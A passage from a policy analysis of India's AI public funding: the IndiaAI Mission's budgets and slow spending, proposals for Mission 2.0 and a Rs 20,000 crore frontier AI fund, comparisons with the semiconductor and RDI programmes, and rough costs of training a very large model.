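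The other defence is that the pillar is only one of several sources of money. MeitY's research programme for IT and electronics, which covers AI among other subjects, has Rs 1,248 crore for 2026–27. The National Research Foundation, which gives grants to universities, is to have Rs 50,000 crore over five years, including Rs 14,000 crore from the central government, according to Takshashila. An Indian professor working on machine unlearning could apply to either.

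These budgets weaken the claim that India spends only Rs 20.46 crore on making AI safe. But neither reserves a share for AI safety, so a proposal on unlearning has to compete with work on quantum computing or medical electronics. Both also fund research that scientists propose, so they do not give the government staff it can assign when it needs to know within a month whether a particular model is safe for hospitals.

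Industry has started to ask for that kind of public expertise. In October 2026 Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the industry association Nasscom, called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient". He pointed to aviation and medicines, where technically competent regulators had made products safer without stopping innovation. He also runs Fractal, one of the companies the Mission chose to build models, so he was arguing for rules that would bind his own firm. Business Standard reported that Ganesh Gopalan of Gnani.ai, another of the chosen companies, wanted any rules to apply equally to foreign models. A regulator would struggle to enforce such rules unless it could test both Indian and foreign models.

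The outlay is reasonable for a small programme of research grants but too small for an institute with permanent testers. Moving 1% of the compute pillar's money to safety would more than triple the outlay. So far, though, administrative delays have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. IndiaAI took ten months to choose five projects, and the next ones are waiting for the government to formally establish the institute. The Data Protection Board received allotments for two years before it could spend them, and a larger safety budget could also go unspent until the institute has a director, staff and a list of models to test.

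## Proposals for a larger mission

Since September 2025, Rs 20,000 crore has been the usual figure proposed for a larger AI programme. It first appeared in reports about doubling the Mission's outlay, and a year later it was the proposed size of a National Frontier AI and Compute Fund. In between, the minister promised a second Mission. The Cabinet does not seem to have approved any of these by early December 2026.

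### The request to double the outlay

In September 2025, AI infrastructure companies and advanced technology startups asked for the Mission's outlay to be doubled, according to *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025). They wanted the extra money to subsidise more GPUs and bring more startups into model building. The infrastructure companies had an interest in this because they would be renting out the GPUs.

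One unnamed source told Das and Aryan that officials wanted to double the outlay "but in blocks", and that talks were under way. But a senior official told them that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. Both accounts could be true if the talks were informal.

Other outlets dropped the denial. By 17 September, the headline of Dutta (2025), *Govt Plans to Double IndiaAI Mission Corpus to ₹20,000 Crore*, described the request as a government plan. Outlook Business also wrote that the government was looking to spend about Rs 20,000 crore over five years. But it took its quotations from Business Standard, which published Das and Aryan's report, so it is not independent confirmation. It also quoted a source who said the amount and timing had not been decided.

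Rs 20,000 crore is roughly twice the existing outlay, so it was probably meant as a new total. That would add about Rs 9,600 crore.

### Mission 2.0

On 30 January 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a second Mission on a "much larger scale". He said the government had "more-or-less" closed the first and should be ready for the second in five or six months, according to Rediff's *India AI Mission 2.0* (2026), a news agency report. MeitY had spent 2.7% of the first Mission's outlay by the end of December, so Vaishnaw presumably meant that its main structures, such as the GPU portal and the first model teams, had been set up. Two days later, the finance minister's budget gave the Mission half of what MeitY had asked for.

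At the India AI Impact Summit on 17 February, Vaishnaw said the second Mission would focus on research, innovation and "AI diffusion", meaning wider use of AI across the economy, and would add to the shared pool of GPUs, according to Bizz Buzz. Telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) adds that he wanted AI to work for small businesses and would borrow from the approach behind UPI, India's payment network. Vajiram & Ravi's *IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026), a summary for civil service exam candidates, also lists chip design and fair payment for content creators.

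The emphasis on small businesses would be the biggest change, because the first Mission's outlay goes mostly to compute, models and startup finance. A garment workshop with 15 employees has no use for a rented H100 GPU, but it might want a tool that reads orders in Tamil and drafts invoices, and someone to show the staff how to use it.

A UPI-style approach would presumably mean a shared public platform on which private companies offer such tools. This would be harder to do than UPI, because a payment is much the same for a tailor and a pharmacist, while AI tools have to fit each trade and somebody has to check that they work.

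The only part of the expansion with a specific figure was the addition of another 20,000 GPUs. PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026) said that the government would add them "in the coming weeks", while Bizz Buzz gave a timeline of six months. The government was still describing the pool as "more than 38 thousand" GPUs in October, so it seems to have missed both targets. Vaishnaw's timeline of five or six months for the second Mission ended in July, apparently without a launch.

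### The National Frontier AI and Compute Fund

The proposed fund was under consultation in September 2026. At Rs 20,000 crore, or about $2.1 billion, it would be almost twice the size of the Mission. If it were additional to the Mission, the two ceilings would total about Rs 30,400 crore. It could also be the money for Mission 2.0 under another name.

K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired senior official from the state of Punjab, wrote to Vaishnaw about the fund on 28 September, before the government had set the rules for it. According to a September 2026 report in Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, he urged Punjab to propose its projects to MeitY while officials were still designing the fund. It is not yet clear who will manage the money, how much of it will be private and what it will buy.

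Past policy suggests two different answers on the private share. In May 2024 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government would pay up to half the cost of building AI computing infrastructure, according to Rediff's *Govt to Fund AI Compute Infrastructure*. The Mission instead subsidised the rental of computing power. By February 2026 Krishnan was defending that choice, saying India would attract private investment by making computing power cheaper to use rather than by subsidising data centres, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*.

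If the government put in all Rs 20,000 crore and private companies matched it, the programme would total Rs 40,000 crore. If Rs 20,000 crore is the combined figure, the public share might be only Rs 10,000 crore, slightly less than the existing Mission's budget.

The fund's name suggests that it would pay for computing power and for models close to the best in the world. In 2023 officials were considering a cluster of 25,000 GPUs at a cost of Rs 8,000–10,000 crore, according to IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs* (2023). At that price, Rs 20,000 crore would buy 50,000 to 62,500 GPUs, although newer chips are likely to cost more. If the government rented instead, at the Mission's price of Rs 323 an hour for a B200, the same amount would rent about 14,000 of them continuously for five years.

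Sidhu asked Vaishnaw to adopt six standards of accountability for the fund, including quarterly figures on how much of India's existing AI computing capacity is in use and annual reports to Parliament. These rules would be useful because the Mission publishes neither its spending by pillar nor regular figures on GPU use, and a fund twice its size could buy more GPUs with the same lack of disclosure.

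The government could also reserve part of the fund for testing the models, since quarterly figures would not make them safer. Even 1% of the fund would be Rs 200 crore, almost ten times the outlay of the Safe & Trusted AI pillar.

Sidhu also wants a share of the money for Punjab. He points to the state's farm and irrigation data, the national centre for AI in agriculture at IIT Ropar, and the need for models in Punjabi. These are sensible projects, but they fit poorly with a fund for frontier AI, because training one very large model requires spending a lot of money on a single project. If all 28 states made the same case and the government divided the fund equally, each would get about Rs 714 crore, less than the Mission has allocated to BharatGen.

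### How Semicon 2.0 and the research fund pay out

Two other programmes show what may happen after an announcement. Semicon 2.0 is the second phase of India's support for the chip industry, and the Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) fund finances technology that private investors consider too risky.

| | IndiaAI Mission, compute pillar | Semicon 2.0 | RDI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlay (Rs crore) | 4,563 | 1,27,500 | 1,00,000 |
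| Main form of support | Subsidy on GPU rental | Incentives that differ by part of the industry | Long loans at little or no interest, and some equity |
| Who gets the money first | The cloud company, after a user has used the GPUs | The chip company, after it meets conditions, if the first phase is a guide | A fund manager, who then finances companies |
| Stage reached in 2026 | 237 projects approved | Rules issued | Rs 14,000 crore committed |

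Semicon 2.0 moved quickly once the finance ministry backed it. The ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee, which examines large spending proposals, had cleared Rs 1.25 lakh crore by 30 June 2026, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). The Cabinet approved Rs 1.275 lakh crore on 15 July, as Free Press Journal's *Cabinet Approves ₹2.19 Lakh Crore Projects Including Semicon 2.0 And Mobile Scheme* reported. *India pledges $20 billion to boost chips and smartphones* (Stan, 2026) put this at $13.3 billion. By the end of August the government had issued the scheme's rules, which open it to startups, research bodies and training institutions as well as manufacturers, according to Business Today's *Semicon 2.0 notified* (2026).

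The AI fund would probably have to go through the same steps. Two months from the finance ministry's approval to published rules is fast, so the fund could still start in 2027, but there is no sign that it has reached the first step.

The government approved the second phase of its chip programme before the first had spent its money. The first phase had an outlay of Rs 76,000 crore and spent Rs 3,524 crore, less than 5% of it, in the 21 months to December 2025. By that precedent, the Mission's low spending need not rule out a larger programme. But the two programmes differ because the government will owe large payments to the ten chip plants it has approved, while much of the Mission's GPU subsidy may never have to be paid.

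The RDI fund makes long-term loans. In Business Standard's *India steps up sovereign capital push to build its deep-tech ecosystem* (2026), S.P. Singh, the official in charge, said that borrowers pay neither interest nor principal for ten years, then repay the loan or convert part of it into shares. To qualify, a company must have a working prototype, be controlled by Indians and own its intellectual property in India.

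A startup that borrowed Rs 100 crore at zero interest in 2027 would still owe Rs 100 crore in 2037, compared with Rs 216 crore at 8% interest. This is a generous subsidy, and the founders would keep more of their company than if they sold shares early at a low price.

However, the money reaches that startup indirectly, because the government chooses fund managers, who then choose companies. In October 2026 it pledged Rs 7,131 crore to 19 new managers, who are expected to raise the same amount privately, according to EconoTimes' *India's Research Fund Commits ₹7,131 Crore to 19 New Managers* (2026). By November, Singh said, the fund had committed Rs 14,000 crore and sanctioned nearly 30 projects.

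"Committed" here is close to "sanctioned" in the Mission's accounts, and does not mean that companies have received the money. In its budget, the government allotted the scheme Rs 20,000 crore for 2025–26 but later cut this by 85%, to Rs 3,000 crore. The Mission's own allotment fell by 60% in the same year.

Private money may also fall short of official hopes. EconoTimes reports that a member of the think-tank NITI Aayog hopes the wider programme will attract nearly Rs 10 lakh crore over about a decade. That would be about ten private rupees for every public rupee, while the new managers are expected to raise one for each.

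Some of the RDI fund already goes to AI. In October the Technology Development Board, a government body that finances companies, agreed to provide Rs 130 crore from the fund to BigEndian Semiconductors, a Bengaluru company developing an AI chip (IANS, *Govt extends Rs 130 crore support to BigEndian*, 2026). That is more than Sarvam's official subsidy from the Mission. A new AI fund would therefore need a purpose that the RDI fund doesn't already serve.

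Neither design suits model training well. Ten years without repayments makes sense for a chip or a medical device that sells for decades, but a language model is out of date within a year or two. A company that borrowed to train one in 2027 would have to repay the loan from sales of a later product. Equity fits this risk better. Paying after milestones, as the chip programme does, would protect the government from paying for a failed training run, but the company would have to raise the money for training first.

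The Mission's unused allotments lapse each March, and its slow spending then leads the finance ministry to allot less. A bigger Mission would have the same problem, but a separate AI fund could avoid it if, like the 50-year RDI fund, it could keep money from one year to the next. Officials could then save for a large project without having to spend by a deadline, though Parliament would have fewer chances to ask how the money was being used.

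### What a very large model would cost

The best argument for more money is that the Mission can't afford to train models near the frontier. Neither Sarvam nor MeitY has published a budget for Sarvam's planned model of more than a trillion parameters, but the company's existing model allows a rough estimate of the cost.

If the new model used ten times as many parameters for each token as Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model and trained on four times as much text, its final training run would take 40 times as much computing. That is about 20 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which would cost around Rs 280 crore at the Mission's six-month price of Rs 139 an hour.

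Most of the cost would fall outside the final training run. Sarvam's final runs used less than a tenth of its GPU allocation, which left the rest for experiments and later training. If the new model's final run used the same share of its compute, the whole project would take 200 million GPU-hours and cost about Rs 2,800 crore, more than the outlay of the Foundation Models pillar. It would occupy about 23,000 H100s for a year, but suppliers offered only 12,896 in the first round of the Mission's tender.

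On these assumptions, Rs 20,000 crore would pay for seven such projects. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three either way, since newer chips do more work per rupee and a more ambitious model would need more text. But it shows why a pool of 38,000 GPUs of mixed types, spread over many data centres, can be half idle and still too small for the largest jobs.

Another argument for a larger programme is that reliance on foreign-owned models and infrastructure could become a strategic weakness, as the consultancy Primus Partners warns in India Education Diary's *AI Sovereignty needs R&D focus* (2026). Primus proposes a way to raise money without a new government fund. Indian law requires large companies to spend part of their profits on social causes, and Primus wants to let them spend this money on research and development, which it says could bring in Rs 4,000 crore.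 This would presumably divert some money from the schools and health projects that companies support now.

The government may soon ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to give priority to Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This would give Indian model builders the customers they lack, but it would leave aircraft engineers, for example, with much weaker tools for hard problems until Indian models improve. The government would then have a stronger reason to pay for better models.

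Rs 20,000 crore over five years is about $420 million a year, which is too little to compete at the frontier of AI. American AI companies raised nearly 700 times that amount from private investors in 2025. The research firm Bernstein made a similar criticism of the existing Mission, describing its fund as "spread thinly across a handful of startups" and saying it "barely registers globally", according to Outlook Business. A larger fund could concentrate its money on one or two teams, but it could do little to make India's spending significant globally. A more realistic aim would be a model good enough for Indian hospitals, courts and the armed forces to use when they can't use a foreign one.

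### Money India already has

The first argument against a new fund is that much of the existing one is unspent. Even if MeitY spends everything allotted for the first three years, about Rs 8,550 crore of the Mission's outlay will remain, nearly as much as the industry wanted to add in 2025. That would pay for three training projects of the size described above. The Cabinet would probably have to move money between pillars and extend the Mission beyond March 2029, but it would not have to increase the total outlay. *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption* (Sachdeva, 2026), an opinion piece, makes this objection in its title.

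Private companies are also paying for much of the infrastructure, and foreign cloud companies get a tax holiday. Vaishnaw said in January that nearly $70 billion was already flowing into infrastructure, and by the February summit he expected more than $200 billion for the whole AI industry within two years. The larger figure is more than 180 times the Mission's outlay at the June 2026 exchange rate. If even a quarter of that money arrives, another public purchase of GPUs will add little to India's total supply.

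Public funding could affect who gets to use data centres, because private ones rent to whoever pays most, but the Mission's rental subsidy can already help with access. Private investment is a weaker argument against funding language models than against funding data centres. Investors who build data centres don't need Indian tenants, and few Indian companies that build language models, apart from Sarvam, have raised much money.

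The other alternative is to subsidise the use of AI. For Rs 20,000 crore, the government could give 10 million small businesses vouchers worth Rs 20,000 each for AI services. At Sarvam's price of about $0.15 per million tokens, each voucher would buy about 1.4 billion tokens, far more than a small shop could use. The main costs would be software, training and support. Nobody has shown that such vouchers would raise the businesses' profits, and some sellers would surely offer poor tools to collect the money. A trial with a few thousand firms could test this for a tiny fraction of the cost, and it would fit Vaishnaw's plans for Mission 2.0.

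On balance, another large purchase of GPUs is hard to justify while so many of the existing ones are idle. Financing one or two large models makes more sense, provided that ministries commit to using them if they pass agreed tests. It may be right to double the outlay "in blocks", as one source put it. The government could release a first block for a single training project and hold back the next until the team had published its results and the figures Sidhu asked for showed that the Mission's GPUs were busy.
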